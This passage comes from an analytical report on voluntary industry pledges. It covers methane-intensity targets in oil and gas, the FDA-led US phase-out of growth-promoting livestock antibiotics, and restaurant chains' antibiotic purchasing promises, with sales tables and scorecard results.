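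The allowances are approximate because they assume that the flights covered the same share of a basin's gas production as of its combined oil and gas production. They are also slightly too high because they count all the gas produced, some of which never reaches the market. But the measurements include some equipment beyond the fields, which the charter's target leaves out. If that equipment accounts for a fifth of the emissions, as it does worldwide, upstream emissions in Haynesville-Bossier would still be about three times the allowance.

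The Permian also looks worse because most of its output is oil. Dividing methane emissions by gas alone counts all of an oil producer's methane but ignores its main product. The IEA divides by the energy in both oil and gas, which gives lower figures for oil fields, and warns that its results are not directly comparable with OGCI's. A company that reports an intensity of 0.2% also needs to explain what it divided by.

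### What the surveys found

MethaneSAT measured methane emissions from 45 oil and gas regions, which together account for half of the world's onshore production, in about a year of operation. None of the basins it measured had a methane intensity of 0.2% or lower, relative to either marketed gas or total energy. Intensities ranged from about 0.6% to more than 20% of marketed gas, and only three of the basins that mainly produce gas were below 1%: Hassi R'Mel in Algeria, and the Appalachian and Haynesville basins.

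These results come from the satellite's own project, and EDF campaigns for methane cuts. The IEA's earlier estimates for Egypt, Iran, Mexico and the United States provide some independent support, as they agreed with the satellite's results. The IEA has since adjusted its figures for several other countries using the new data, so agreement for those countries proves little.

The finding does not show that any signatory has broken its promise, because the deadline is 2030 and basin totals include emissions from companies that did not sign. A careful operator in Appalachia might already be below 0.2% while its neighbours are far above. But the industry as a whole would have to change a great deal in a few years to get below 0.2%.

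In the United States the main dispute has been about official inventories. MacKay and colleagues analysed 32 flights over 12 basins, covering areas that produce 70% of the onshore oil and gas in the 48 contiguous states. They estimated that the industry emitted about 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year in those areas, or 1.6% of the methane it produced. The EPA's inventory put emissions from the same areas at 1.6 million tonnes, about a fifth as much. The inventory was for 2020 and the flights took place in 2023, but the researchers thought emissions were unlikely to have changed that much.

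The error in the national total is probably smaller. The EPA attributed another 6.1 million tonnes to the areas that the aircraft did not survey, even though they produce only 30% of the oil and gas. If those areas emitted at the same rate as the surveyed ones, the national total would be about 11 million tonnes, roughly one and a half times the EPA's 7.7 million. MethaneSAT similarly found emissions 50% higher than in two widely cited inventories. But in basins that mainly produce oil, its measurements were 30% lower than the inventories, so emission factors do not always understate emissions.

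Researchers had found similar gaps between reported and measured emissions in the United States more than ten years earlier. Canada has since begun including atmospheric measurements in its official inventory, which has significantly narrowed the gap there. In Colorado, an aerial survey of production sites by university researchers and the state health department found emissions at least twice as high as companies' inventories showed, according to the news site Capital & Main.

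### Checking a company's own report

A basin total cannot show whether a particular company reported accurately. *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements* (Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) describes the first pilot of a system for checking individual companies' reports. The pilot covers a Wyoming site that the producer Jonah Energy reports at Level 5. The site is isolated from others, which makes it easier to tell whose methane an aircraft has measured.

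The pilot compares Jonah's figure with MethaneAIR data and with measurements from a second set of flights, which Jonah commissioned. One of the researchers works for Jonah. The site is in the Greater Green River basin, where MacKay and colleagues measured 7.9 times as much oil and gas methane as the EPA had reported, the widest gap in their survey. The pilot's published abstract gives no figures, so readers cannot tell from it whether Jonah's report was accurate. If the partnership extended such checks to many sites and published the results, companies would find it much harder to claim they had kept a methane pledge when they had not.

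### Signs of improvement

OGCI (2025) reports that its 12 members have cut their combined upstream methane intensity by 62% since 2017, and that independent reviewers examined the data. This is the strongest evidence that a voluntary methane target has worked, but reviewing a company's calculations does not replace measuring emissions at its fields, and selling a leaky field can lower a company's figure without any repairs. Most international oil companies also exclude joint ventures operated by others from their methane targets, although these ventures provide about half of their production.

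Better reporting is easier to document than lower emissions. OGMP 2.0 says its members produce around 45% of the world's oil and gas, but only 7% of world output had reached Level 5 in 2024. Level 5 sites reported an average methane intensity of about 0.1% in energy terms, 10 to 20 times lower than estimates for the global industry. Well-run sites were probably the first to reach Level 5, so the figure does not show that measuring reduced their emissions.

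Coverage also varies widely by country. The partnership's members produce 99% of Norway's oil and gas but only 9% of Turkmenistan's, where IEA estimates that methane intensity is among the highest in the world. Low coverage does not necessarily mean high emissions. The partnership covers none of Saudi Arabia's output, but IEA rates Saudi producers relatively well and MethaneSAT found low emissions there.

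EDF's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025), a joint assessment with IEA and the UN's methane observatory, scored 116 companies on their targets, plans and disclosure. Companies that took part in the charter, OGCI or the partnership scored noticeably higher. Part of the advantage is automatic, because IEA assumes that every charter signatory aims to achieve the targets, which make up six of the 25 measures. The scores also rate companies' disclosures rather than their emissions. Only seven of the 116 had a credible public plan for cutting methane, though most of the data came from 2023, before the charter could have had much effect.

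An industry coalition's 2025 survey found for the second year that Appalachia had the lowest methane intensity of any major American basin, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. MacKay and colleagues' aircraft measurements also found that Appalachia's intensity was among the lowest, which makes the industry's result more credible. The IEA estimates that upstream methane intensity worldwide has fallen by about 10% since 2019.

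### From detection to repair

Methane intensity has fallen only enough to offset the growth in production. Oil and gas output reached a record in 2025, and the IEA found no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels were falling. It estimates that average upstream intensity is still around 1%, and that existing technology could bring it below 0.2%.

The UN's Methane Alert and Response System uses more than 35 satellite instruments to find large leaks, then notifies the government concerned. In 2025 only about 12% of its alerts received a response, and a response may only provide information about the leak. Governments that had named an official to receive the alerts responded to nearly a third of them, while 14 governments that had received alerts but named nobody responded to 2%. Naming an official probably helps, but governments that do so may also care more about methane already. Argentina,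 Brazil, Mexico and Yemen responded to almost all of their alerts.

The IEA calculates that if every country had dealt with its leaks on the recommended schedule, the industry would have emitted about 6 million tonnes less methane in 2025, roughly 7% of its total. Faster repairs would help, but most of the methane comes from sources that do not trigger an alert.

Companies may delay repairs even when the repairs would pay for themselves. The company that owns the equipment may not own the gas, so someone else gets the money from fixing a leak. Other companies prefer to spend on higher-profile projects, or have no practical way to sell the gas they capture. Large producers often sell ageing wells to smaller operators that cannot afford new equipment. These obstacles help explain why companies leave so much methane uncaptured, even though cutting methane emissions from all fossil fuels by three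 quarters would cost less than 2% of the industry's annual net income.

Outside checking also depends on funding. EDF lost contact with MethaneSAT in June 2025, little more than a year after launch. The satellite cost $88 million, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. Other satellites still detect large plumes, but MethaneSAT was also designed to capture small, scattered sources. Its results give a baseline for judging the charter, but nobody can repeat the same survey in 2030 without a successor.

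### Laws behind the pledges

Less than 10% of the world's oil and gas production comes from companies with a voluntary methane pledge in countries without a national one, so the industry rarely acts without governments. The European Union has the most ambitious rule for imports. Since May 2025 importers have had to report where their fuel comes from and how producers control methane. From 2030 imported oil, gas and coal must also meet a limit on methane intensity. The charter's deadline is the same year, so exporters have a commercial reason to keep their promise.

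An exporter could comply without reducing any emissions by sending its cleanest gas to Europe and the rest elsewhere. Certificates carry a similar risk because, if importers can buy them from any clean producer in the same country, the producer that ships the gas has no reason to repair its leaks. The Norwegian hydropower certificates had the same weakness. Tracing each shipment to the field is more demanding but more likely to cut emissions. In December 2025 EU energy ministers endorsed both certification and tracing as ways to comply. The IEA estimates that if China, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined the EU in requiring 0.2%, and exporters fully complied, upstream emissions would fall by about 20%.

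Binding rules have a better record than voluntary pledges. Norway banned non-emergency flaring in 1971, has taxed venting and flaring since 2015, and now has the lowest methane intensity of any country. MethaneSAT measurements of the Delaware basin, part of the Permian, showed that methane intensity in New Mexico, which has strong state rules, was less than half that in neighbouring Texas, which lacks them. Other differences between the two states may account for some of the gap, but producers in both work the same basin.

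The United States, by contrast, has delayed its federal methane rules. By spring 2026 the government had extended some compliance deadlines for oil and gas producers until January 2027. Congress created a fee on wasted methane in 2022 but later postponed it until 2034, four years after the charter's deadline. Unless that changes, a company that misses its 2030 target in Texas will not have to pay the fee.

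## The US phase-out of growth-promoting antibiotics

American makers of livestock antibiotics agreed in 2014 to stop labelling certain drugs for making animals grow faster. This was much simpler than keeping a methane pledge, which requires an oil company to find and fix leaks at a great many sites. All the drug makers had kept their promise by January 2017, and sales of those drugs fell by a third within a year. But farmers could still use the same drugs to prevent disease, and sales rose sharply in 2024.

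The promise covered medically important antibiotics, the classes that doctors also use to treat people, such as penicillins and tetracyclines. It left out ionophores, which chicken farmers use against a parasitic gut disease, according to the trade website The Poultry Site.

### How antibiotics in feed breed resistance

A few of the billions of bacteria in an animal's gut may carry a gene that lets them survive a particular antibiotic. When the animal eats the drug, the other bacteria die or multiply more slowly, and the resistant ones take their place. As an invented example, suppose that one bacterium in a million is resistant, that the bacteria divide twice a day, and that a low dose leaves the susceptible ones with 10% fewer offspring at each division. About 19 in a million are resistant after two weeks, and half are resistant after 66 days. Even a weak effect can therefore matter if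 it lasts long enough.

To promote growth, farmers mixed low doses of antibiotics into the feed or water of whole herds and flocks, which exposed bacteria to the drugs for long periods. A WHO expert meeting in 1997 concluded that long exposure to low doses may favour resistant bacteria more than a short course at full strength. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for animals, cites that meeting and many experiments in its review of the evidence, *The Judicious Use of Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs in Food-Producing Animals* (2012).

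In one of these experiments, pigs fed a growth-promoting antibiotic mixture for 14 days ended up with more resistance genes than their untreated littermates, and a wider variety, including genes against antibiotics that were not in the mixture. Resistance may also fall when farms stop using the drugs. On American poultry farms that had just switched to organic methods, 17% of samples of one gut bacterium resisted several antibiotics, compared with 84% on conventional farms, though organic farms also differ in other ways.

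Resistant bacteria can reach people on meat. A Seattle-area study published in 1984 compared *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, from shop-bought poultry and from patients. About 33% of the bacteria from poultry and 30% of those from patients resisted tetracycline. The similar rates suggest a common source, but they do not show how many people farm antibiotics have harmed, because doctors' prescriptions also promote resistance.

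### Thirty-four years without a ban

In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of low-dose penicillin and tetracyclines in feed, saying that nobody had shown these uses to be safe. Critics said there was too little evidence that resistant bacteria from animals commonly caused serious illness in people. Congress told the agency to do more research before going ahead.

In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the data could neither prove nor disprove a danger to human health from antibiotics in animal feed, and warned that the studies needed to settle the question might be impossible. In 1988 an Institute of Medicine committee found considerable indirect evidence of a danger but little direct evidence. The FDA left its 1977 proposals open, and the drugs remained on the market.

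In 1999 and 2005, campaigners petitioned the FDA to act. In May 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and four of the petitioners sued the agency for failing to act, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2014). That November the FDA rejected the petitions, and in December it cancelled the 1977 proposals, according to *NEWS SCAN* (2011) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

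The FDA said in the Federal Register (2011) that voluntary reform was the best use of its resources and that it could still begin withdrawal proceedings if the results were unsatisfactory. To withdraw an approval on safety grounds, the agency has to produce enough evidence to raise serious questions about the drug. The manufacturer then has to show that the drug is safe. This is much easier for the agency than proving that a drug has made people ill, but manufacturers can contest the evidence at a hearing.

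According to Karst (2014), in *Second Circuit Overturns Win for Nonprofit Groups in Litigation with FDA*, two magistrate judges ruled for the campaigners in March and June 2012. Between them, they found that the FDA had to go ahead with hearings on penicillin and tetracyclines and had acted arbitrarily in rejecting the petitions.

In July 2014 an appeals court reversed both rulings by a 2–1 vote. The majority held that Congress had not required the FDA to hold hearings whenever its officials had concerns about a drug. Chief Judge Katzmann (2014), dissenting in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, pointed out that the FDA had declared in 1977 that these uses had not been shown to be safe, and had never abandoned that position. After the ruling, only the FDA could decide whether to carry out its threat.

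### What the FDA asked for

The FDA's 2012 review, known as Guidance 209, set out two principles. Farmers should give medically important antibiotics to animals only when the animals' health requires it, and only with a veterinarian's involvement. The FDA considered the drugs necessary for health when they were used to treat, control or prevent disease, but not when they were used to make animals grow faster or use feed more efficiently.

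Guidance 213, *New Animal Drugs and New Animal Drug Combination Products* (December 2013), set out a procedure for applying these principles. The FDA listed every affected product on its website, gave manufacturers three months to say whether they would take part, and promised to publish a summary of the replies. Each participating manufacturer would then apply to remove growth claims from its labels and to end over-the-counter sales of its feed and water products. In most cases it only had to submit a new label, with no new safety studies.

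Farmers would need a prescription for drugs in drinking water and a veterinarian's written order, called a veterinary feed directive, for drugs in feed. The FDA expected the manufacturers to finish within three years and would consider using its existing legal powers if progress was inadequate by then.

Manufacturers could ignore the guidance, but once one removed a growth claim from a drug's label, feeding the drug for growth became illegal. Federal law prohibits anyone from using medicated feed in a way that its label does not allow. A binding regulation also governs veterinary feed directives, and the FDA set out to revise it through formal rulemaking during the same three years so that veterinarians and feed mills could handle many more orders. The FDA was prepared to extend the manufacturers' deadline if the revised regulation was late.

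By January 2017 the manufacturers had withdrawn all the growth claims and put the remaining uses in feed and water under veterinary oversight. Over-the-counter sales of other forms ended later, between 2022 and 2023. The manufacturers therefore kept their pledge on labels. They could not easily go back on it, because a drug maker would have needed the FDA's approval to restore a growth claim, whereas Lorillard had been able to leave the cigarette makers' Code simply by resigning.

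The voluntary approach achieved in about three years what the FDA had failed to do in the previous 34. However, the FDA had not pushed its 1977 proposals to a decision, so it is unclear how long a determined attempt at a ban would have taken.

### Why every manufacturer agreed

On 30 June 2014 the FDA announced that all the manufacturers had agreed, according to the chicken industry's NCC Washington Report (2014). The agency needed consent only from a small number of drug makers, not from the many thousands of farmers who used their products. With a public list of products, everyone would also have known which companies had not agreed.

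A manufacturer that gave up its growth claims alone would have lost customers to its rivals, as in the two-firm example at the start. The guidance removed much of this risk by giving every company the same deadline, and the FDA encouraged companies to coordinate their changes where products were related. The drug makers could move together because a regulator had organised the change, whereas antitrust law required members of the banks' climate alliance to set their targets independently.

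The FDA's threat was also credible. In January 2012 it had issued a binding order prohibiting most uses of cephalosporins, another important class of antibiotics, in food animals, including for disease prevention, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. The manufacturers also had to reply to the FDA while the campaigners' court victories were still under appeal. If the appeal had failed, makers of penicillin and tetracycline feeds might have had to defend their products' safety at hearings, whatever the FDA preferred. The appeal succeeded less than a month after the FDA announced that every company had agreed.

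Finally, the guidance was narrower than the 1977 proposals, which would have ended low-dose use of penicillin and tetracyclines in feed. It ended only the growth claims, so a manufacturer could drop that claim from a product and still sell it to the same farmer for preventing disease. The manufacturer could also apply for a new disease claim if it had evidence that the drug worked.

These four conditions were present at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But the companies made a real concession, because their sales then fell sharply.

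### What happened to sales

The FDA had asked for new labels to get farmers to use antibiotics more sparingly and so slow the spread of resistance. Neither guidance set a target for reducing use or resistance. The best available measure is annual sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals, which a 2008 law requires manufacturers to report. The totals in the table come from FDA (2024), except the 2024 figure, which comes from Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), a campaign group's analysis of federal data.

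| Year | Sales (million kg) | Compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9.48 | −2% |
| 2015 | 9.70 | peak |
| 2016 | 8.36 | −14% |
| 2017 | 5.56 | −43% |
| 2018 | 6.03 | −38% |
| 2019 | 6.19 | −36% |
| 2020 | 6.00 | −38% |
| 2021 | 5.99 | −38% |
| 2022 | 6.25 | −36% |
| 2023 | 6.13 | −37% |
| 2024 | 7.10 | −27% |

Sales fell most steeply in 2017, the year the new labels took full effect, which is good evidence that the labels reduced sales. They were probably not the only cause. Sales had already dropped by 14% in 2016, while some manufacturers may still have been changing their labels, and large chicken companies were cutting antibiotics under their own pledges.

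How much of the fall has lasted depends partly on the base year, as it did for the pan maker's emissions. The FDA finds that sales in 2024 were 27% lower than at their 2015 peak. In *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications*, the Environmental Working Group finds that they were 28% higher than at their 2017 low. Both figures are correct, because annual sales fell by 4.1 million kilograms between 2015 and 2017 and then rose by 1.5 million by 2024.

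Total sales also depend on the number and size of animals. Farm Forward used the FDA's weight-adjusted data, which begin in 2016, to compare each species with its own earlier level. By 2024, sales per kilogram of animal had fallen by 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs, which together account for 84% of all sales. Sales per kilogram had fallen much further for chickens but risen by 14% for turkeys, to the highest level in the FDA's data.

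The FDA attributes the 16% rise in 2024 partly to disease. Its *Questions and Answers* mentions avian influenza in poultry and dairy cattle, and an outbreak in poultry of avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. Antibiotics do not work against viruses, but farmers use them against the bacterial infections that often follow.

Poultry diseases cannot account for most of the increase. Tetracyclines and penicillins make up about nine tenths of the antibiotics sold for turkeys. Their sales for turkeys rose by about 134,000 kilograms, or 14% of the total increase of 969,000 kilograms. Sales for chickens rose by 79% from a low base and account for roughly another 13%. Nearly three quarters of the increase must therefore have come mainly from pigs and cattle. Avian influenza in dairy herds may explain some of it, but the FDA has not estimated how much.

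Critics blame the way farmers raise animals. EWG notes that total US meat production rose by less than 1% in 2024 and suspects that more animals were living in crowded conditions. Crowding could explain why farms use so many antibiotics, but it probably does not change fast enough to explain a 16% jump in one year by itself. It could still make an outbreak worse. Farm Forward cites veterinary advice that better ventilation, cleaner litter and more space make metapneumovirus much less severe in turkeys, and notes that British producers have dealt with the virus since the 1980s and have still cut their antibiotic use.

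The FDA published the 2024 figures in December 2025, and they were still the latest available to Farm Forward in November 2026. It will take several more years of data to tell whether 2024 was an exception or the start of a trend.

### Prevention and growth promotion

The FDA's more recent guidance distinguishes three legitimate uses. Treatment is for animals that a veterinarian has diagnosed as ill, control is for a whole group in which some animals are ill, and prevention is for a group in which nobody has found the disease but a veterinarian expects it. Prevention and growth promotion can therefore look the same, because in both cases the farmer gives antibiotics to apparently healthy animals.

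The doses for growth promotion and disease prevention can also overlap. Suppose a label used to allow 20 grams of a drug per tonne of feed for faster growth, and 20 to 50 grams to prevent a gut infection. After the manufacturer deletes the growth claim, a farmer whose veterinarian agrees that the infection is a risk can keep mixing in 20 grams, and the animals' gut bacteria are exposed to the same drug as before. The animals may still grow faster, which the FDA accepts as a possible side benefit of better health, according to The Poultry Site.

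The FDA's defence is that a veterinarian now has to identify a specific disease and judge that the animals are at risk of it. The agency also expects veterinarians to consider reasonable alternatives. In Guidance 213, it gives the example of cattle that are more prone to infection after the stress of transport, and says it is not judicious to drug healthy animals with no sign of a particular risk. The requirement could stop some careless use, but it relies heavily on the veterinarian's judgement. WHO goes further, recommending that farmers stop using antibiotics routinely to prevent disease.

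The drop in 2017 sales shows that farmers did not simply relabel all their growth promotion as prevention, which would have left sales roughly unchanged. But some of the remaining sales could be for preventive use that serves the same purpose as growth promotion did, and the sales data cannot show how much.

### Drugs with no time limit

The labels on many older feed drugs set no limit on how long farmers can use them. The FDA approved many of these drugs decades ago, when resistance was a less pressing concern, and in 2026 it counted more than 100 of them (FDA, 2026). Under Guidance 213, manufacturers had to specify how long treatment would last for any new disease claim, but they could keep existing open-ended claims. For example, cattle farmers can feed tylosin continuously to reduce liver abscesses. Tylosin belongs to the same family as azithromycin, which doctors prescribe for people,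 and there is concern that feeding it for as long as 100 days breeds resistance to the whole family, according to CIDRAP's *FDA issues new guidance on antibiotic use in food-producing animals*.

The FDA announced in September 2016 that it would deal with these labels next. It included this aim in a five-year plan in 2018, published a concept paper in 2021 and a draft in 2023, and issued the final version, Guidance 273, in February 2026 (FDA's *Defining Durations of Use for Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs* (2026)). Manufacturers should have new labels approved within about three years. If they meet that deadline, the change will be complete more than 12 years after the FDA's first announcement.

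Guidance 273 is voluntary, like its predecessor. It asks each manufacturer to propose a typical range for how long a drug should be used and a maximum that veterinarians cannot exceed. Instructions such as "feed until market weight" do not count as a maximum. Once the FDA approves a maximum, it will bind farmers, because using medicated feed outside its approved terms is illegal. But the maximum applies only to a single course, and the FDA leaves each manufacturer to propose and justify its length.

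The FDA received 4,511 comments on its draft, all but 16 of them from individuals or campaign letters. Most of these asked for a tighter limit of 21 days and for data showing that the chosen durations would not increase resistance, according to the Federal Register's *Defining Durations of Use for Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs* (2026). Drug companies, veterinary organisations and academics were concerned about the timetable and worried that veterinarians might routinely authorise the longest duration on the label. In response to these concerns, the FDA revised the timetable and added the typical range, but it did not adopt the 21-day limit.

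In the gut bacteria example, about 83 bacteria in a million would be resistant after 21 days, compared with half of them after 66 days. The effect of a real limit would be less clear-cut, especially if farmers repeated the course, but it would directly reduce the bacteria's exposure. Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, one of the groups that had sued the FDA, told CIDRAP that Guidance 273 was unlikely to have much impact because manufacturers will set durations by what the animal needs. He noted that FDA guidance from 2003 had recommended against more than 21 days of use where the risk of resistance was high or medium. The FDA replies that shorter, better-defined use will reduce exposure while leaving veterinarians room to treat different cases. Both sides are predicting the effect of labels that do not yet exist. If manufacturers comply by proposing maximums close to current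 practice, the guidance will have little effect, as Roach expects.

### What nobody measures

The FDA can check every label and knows how much of each class of drug manufacturers sell, but it does not know which animals received the drugs or why, because the United States has no system for collecting nationally representative data on use. Sales can differ from use, since a farmer may keep a drug for a later year or never give it to an animal. Manufacturers also only estimate how their sales are divided among species. The public cannot trace sales to particular companies because the law protects company names as confidential business information.

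The FDA has funded pilot projects to collect data from farms and has explored a partnership with industry to collect it nationally. For now, some of the most detailed figures come from the industry. According to Farm Forward, a poultry association's survey covering more than 72% of American turkey production found that tetracycline use in feed more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. The survey is voluntary, but the industry is unlikely to have exaggerated such unflattering findings.

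Resistance is even harder to link to the label changes. Government laboratories test bacteria from patients, shop-bought meat and farm animals, but doctors' prescriptions also affect the results. Between 2017 and 2019, a drug-resistant strain of *Salmonella* linked to raw turkey products made 358 Americans ill and put 133 in hospital. Investigators found genes associated with ampicillin resistance in about half of the samples tested, and genes associated with tetracycline resistance in roughly a third. Farmers use tetracyclines and penicillins, the family that includes ampicillin, heavily in turkeys. A connection to farm use is therefore plausible, but the outbreak does not show when or how the strain became resistant.

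In June 2026 Farm Forward and 64 other groups petitioned the FDA to set targets for reducing antibiotic use in each livestock sector. The agency had not replied by 21 October. In Guidance 273, the FDA cites the success of Guidance 213 as a reason to rely on voluntary changes again. It also repeats its warning that it may consider further action if manufacturers have not made enough progress after about three years.

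## Restaurant and meat company promises on antibiotics

The FDA asked drug makers to stop selling antibiotics to make livestock grow faster. Several large restaurant chains went further and promised customers that they would buy only chicken raised without medically important antibiotics, or without any antibiotics. Sales of medically important drugs for chickens fell by 72% between 2016 and 2020. Some of these chains also made promises about beef but have published almost nothing to show that they kept them.

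### Why chicken was easier than beef

A restaurant chain can change farming practices without a law by writing a rule into its purchasing contracts. If McDonald's accepts only chicken raised without certain antibiotics, a supplier must comply or lose the account. The supplier may find it simpler to use the same feed for all its birds, in which case the rule also affects the chicken it sells to other customers.

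Restaurant pledges on antibiotics work well for chicken because a few companies control almost every step of production. Tyson and Perdue, two of the largest, own hatcheries, feed mills and slaughterhouses, and they own the birds even while contract farmers raise them. Their managers can change the feed of huge numbers of birds at once, and they know which drugs each flock received. A beef calf, by contrast, may pass from a ranch to a grazing farm, then to a feedlot and a slaughterhouse. Each owner decides separately about antibiotics, and the restaurant usually has no contract with the earlier owners.

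Chickens also have less time to fall ill. Some breeds reach market weight in as little as six weeks, while beef cattle usually live well over a year. USPOULTRY's industry report *Antibiotic Stewardship Within U.S. Poultry Production* (2025) notes that even turkeys are more prone to illness than chickens and need larger doses, because they live longer and weigh more. Meghan Davis, a former dairy veterinarian at Johns Hopkins University, makes a similar point about cows and pigs in Sentient's *McDonald's, Subway and Taco Bell Fail to Meet Antibiotic Reduction Commitments*.

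Burger chains have a further problem, because they buy only part of the animal. Suppose a steer yields 500 pounds of meat, including 200 pounds of mince, and raising it with fewer antibiotics costs an extra $100. If the buyers of every cut share the cost, each pays 20 cents more per pound. If only the burger chain cares, it has to pay 50 cents more per pound, unless the producer can persuade steak buyers to pay a share.

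Campaigners reply that suitable beef is already on the market. Food Animal Concerns Trust's *USDA Says the Beef is There, so Where are the Restaurants?* (2025) cites a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) finding that more than a third of American beef cattle receive no antibiotics in their feed, which is how cattle get most of their antibiotics. This weakens the excuse that no such beef exists, but a chain would still have to trace those animals through several owners and compete with other buyers for the meat.

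### What the labels allow

Companies use similar phrases for quite different promises.

| Claim | Medically important antibiotics | Antibiotics used only in animals |
|---|---|---|
| "No antibiotics ever" or "raised without antibiotics" | None | None |
| "No antibiotics important to human medicine" | None | Allowed, including to prevent disease |
| No "routine" antibiotics | Allowed for some purposes, depending on the company's definition | Usually allowed |

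Farmers in a "no antibiotics ever" programme can still treat sick animals with antibiotics, but they have to sell the meat without the claim. Under the looser "important to human medicine" claim, this rule applies only to medically important drugs.

A chicken company that switches from "no antibiotics ever" to the looser claim can give its birds ionophores, which control a parasitic gut disease, and can use avilamycin and bacitracin against necrotic enteritis, a bacterial gut disease. It cannot use tetracyclines or penicillin. The switch probably matters little for resistance in human medicine, and might even reduce the need for more important drugs by preventing gut disease. But the company gives up a promise that customers could easily understand.

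Carbadox, an antibiotic for pigs, is not important to human medicine, but the FDA has been trying to ban it because of evidence that its residues could cause cancer. In 2024 Chipotle was the only one of 20 surveyed chains that explicitly excluded carbadox from its meat, according to Food Safety Magazine. The bakery chain Panera excluded carbadox from its pork until it rescinded its antibiotics policy.

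### The main promises and what became of them

| Company and meat | Promise | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdue, chicken | No antibiotics ever | Announced on completion in 2016 | Kept |
| McDonald's, US chicken | March 2015: stop buying chicken raised with medically important antibiotics | 2017 | Kept, a year early |
| Tyson, chicken | April 2015: try to end use of human antibiotics in US flocks | September 2017 | Went further, with "no antibiotics ever" on its main brand; dropped that claim from some products from 2023 |
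| Chick-fil-A, chicken | 2014: no antibiotics ever | 2019 | Met, then loosened in 2024 |
| KFC, US chicken | April 2017: no antibiotics important to human medicine | End of 2018 | Campaigners gave its policies an A in 2024 |
| Panera, several meats | Raised without antibiotics | None | Abandoned by 2024 |
| McDonald's, beef | December 2018: measure use and set reduction targets | End of 2020 | Set no reduction targets; replaced them in 2022 |
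| Subway, beef and pork | 2015: no routine antibiotics | 2025 | No public report |
| Taco Bell, beef | 2019: cut use by 25% | 2025 | No public report on the target |

McDonald's, Subway and Taco Bell all stopped selling chicken raised with medically important antibiotics in the United States, according to a 2026 report by campaign groups, described in Sentient. All three then fell short on their beef promises or stopped talking about them. The same companies made both promises, so insincerity cannot easily explain the difference. A better explanation is the control that chicken companies have over their birds.

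The retreats on chicken had other causes. Chick-fil-A had moved steadily towards its 2019 goal, and Baertlein, in *Study alleges U.S. fast food still mostly raised on antibiotics*, reported meaningful progress years before the deadline. In March 2024 the company announced that it would accept chicken given antibiotics used only in animals, to maintain its supply of high-quality chicken. Tyson had begun a similar switch in 2023, saying that science supported the looser standard. This probably made chicken raised without any antibiotics scarcer, which would have made the stricter promise harder for Tyson's customers to keep.

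McDonald's promise on chicken was easier to keep partly because suppliers had already begun to change. Perdue announced in September 2014, six months before McDonald's made its promise, that it had stopped using antibiotics in its hatcheries. McDonald's promise may have sped up the change in the rest of the industry.

### The scorecards

From 2015 a coalition including the Natural Resources Defense Council and Consumer Reports graded the 25 largest American restaurant chains in a report series called *Chain Reaction*. The groups based the grades on the chains' public policies and survey answers. In the first report Chipotle and Panera received an A, Chick-fil-A a B, and McDonald's and Dunkin' Donuts a C, while the other 20 failed.

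In 2019 the groups graded only beef, which chains had neglected. Their standard, based on WHO recommendations, was that producers should use antibiotics only to treat animals with a diagnosed illness or, in limited circumstances, to control a verified outbreak (*Chain Reaction V Executive Summary*, 2019). CIDRAP (2019) reports that fifteen chains received an F because they had no public policy against routine antibiotic use in beef. Wendy's got a D+ for a commitment that covered a single antibiotic.

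A 2024 successor to the series found that 15 of 20 chains had meaningful policies on chicken, but that most had none for beef, pork or turkey. Chipotle received an A+, while Panera fell from an A to a D. CIDRAP's *Most fast-food chains aren't making the grade on antibiotic policies* quotes the finding that the sector was "moving in the wrong direction".

The grades are useful for identifying which chains have made promises, but they are a poor measure of antibiotic use. Taco Bell's promise to cut use in beef by 25% earned it a D in 2019 and again in 2021. In 2024 the same promise helped to raise its grade to a C, although the company had not yet reported meeting it. McDonald's earned a C for its beef policy in 2019, a year after promising to set targets that it never set. The groups also changed which meats they graded, so a chain's grades are not strictly comparable between reports.

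### Did the promises reduce antibiotic use?

The FDA's sales figures provide a better test. Guidance 213, which ended growth promotion, applied to all livestock, so if it had been the only cause of the fall in antibiotic sales, sales for chickens should have fallen no more than sales for other animals. The chicken figures to 2022 come from the National Chicken Council's *FDA Releases 2022 Antimicrobial Sales Data*. Those for 2023 and 2024 are estimates based on percentages EWG reports.

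| Year | Sales for chickens (thousand kg) | Sales for all other livestock (million kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 509 | 7.85 |
| 2017 | 268 | 5.29 |
| 2018 | 222 | 5.81 |
| 2019 | 193 | 6.00 |
| 2020 | 142 | 5.86 |
| 2021 | 158 | 5.83 |
| 2022 | 152 | 6.10 |
| 2023 | about 145 | 5.98 |
| 2024 | about 260 | 6.84 |

In 2017, when the new labels took effect, antibiotic sales fell by 47% for chickens and by 33% for other animals. Over the next three years, sales fell by another 47% for chickens but rose by 11% for other animals. The guidance cannot explain the second fall for chickens, which happened as the pledge deadlines at Tyson, KFC and Chick-fil-A passed.

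Chicken companies also largely stopped using antibiotics in hatcheries, where they used to inject eggs or newly hatched chicks, mainly with gentamicin. The share of chicks receiving antibiotics in the hatchery fell from 90% in 2013 to less than 1% in 2024, even though Guidance 213 covered drugs in feed and water, not these injections. These figures come from Mindwalk Consulting Group's *On-Farm Antimicrobial Usage in Broiler Chicken Production*, which collects data from companies that raise about 87% of American meat chickens. Companies take part voluntarily, and the poultry industry funds the work with some support from the FDA.

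Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust (FACT), one of the groups behind the scorecards, credits both pressure from large meat buyers and decisions by Tyson and Perdue, according to Public News Service (2024). These influences are hard to separate because Tyson and Perdue also sold to those buyers. Together, the companies' and buyers' promises probably account for a good part of the fall after 2017. By 2026 the chicken industry used about a tenth as much antibiotic per pound of meat as the cattle or pig industries, according to Earthjustice's *65 Organizations Urge FDA to End Routine Antibiotic Use in Livestock Operations*, though chickens' short lives account for some of that gap.

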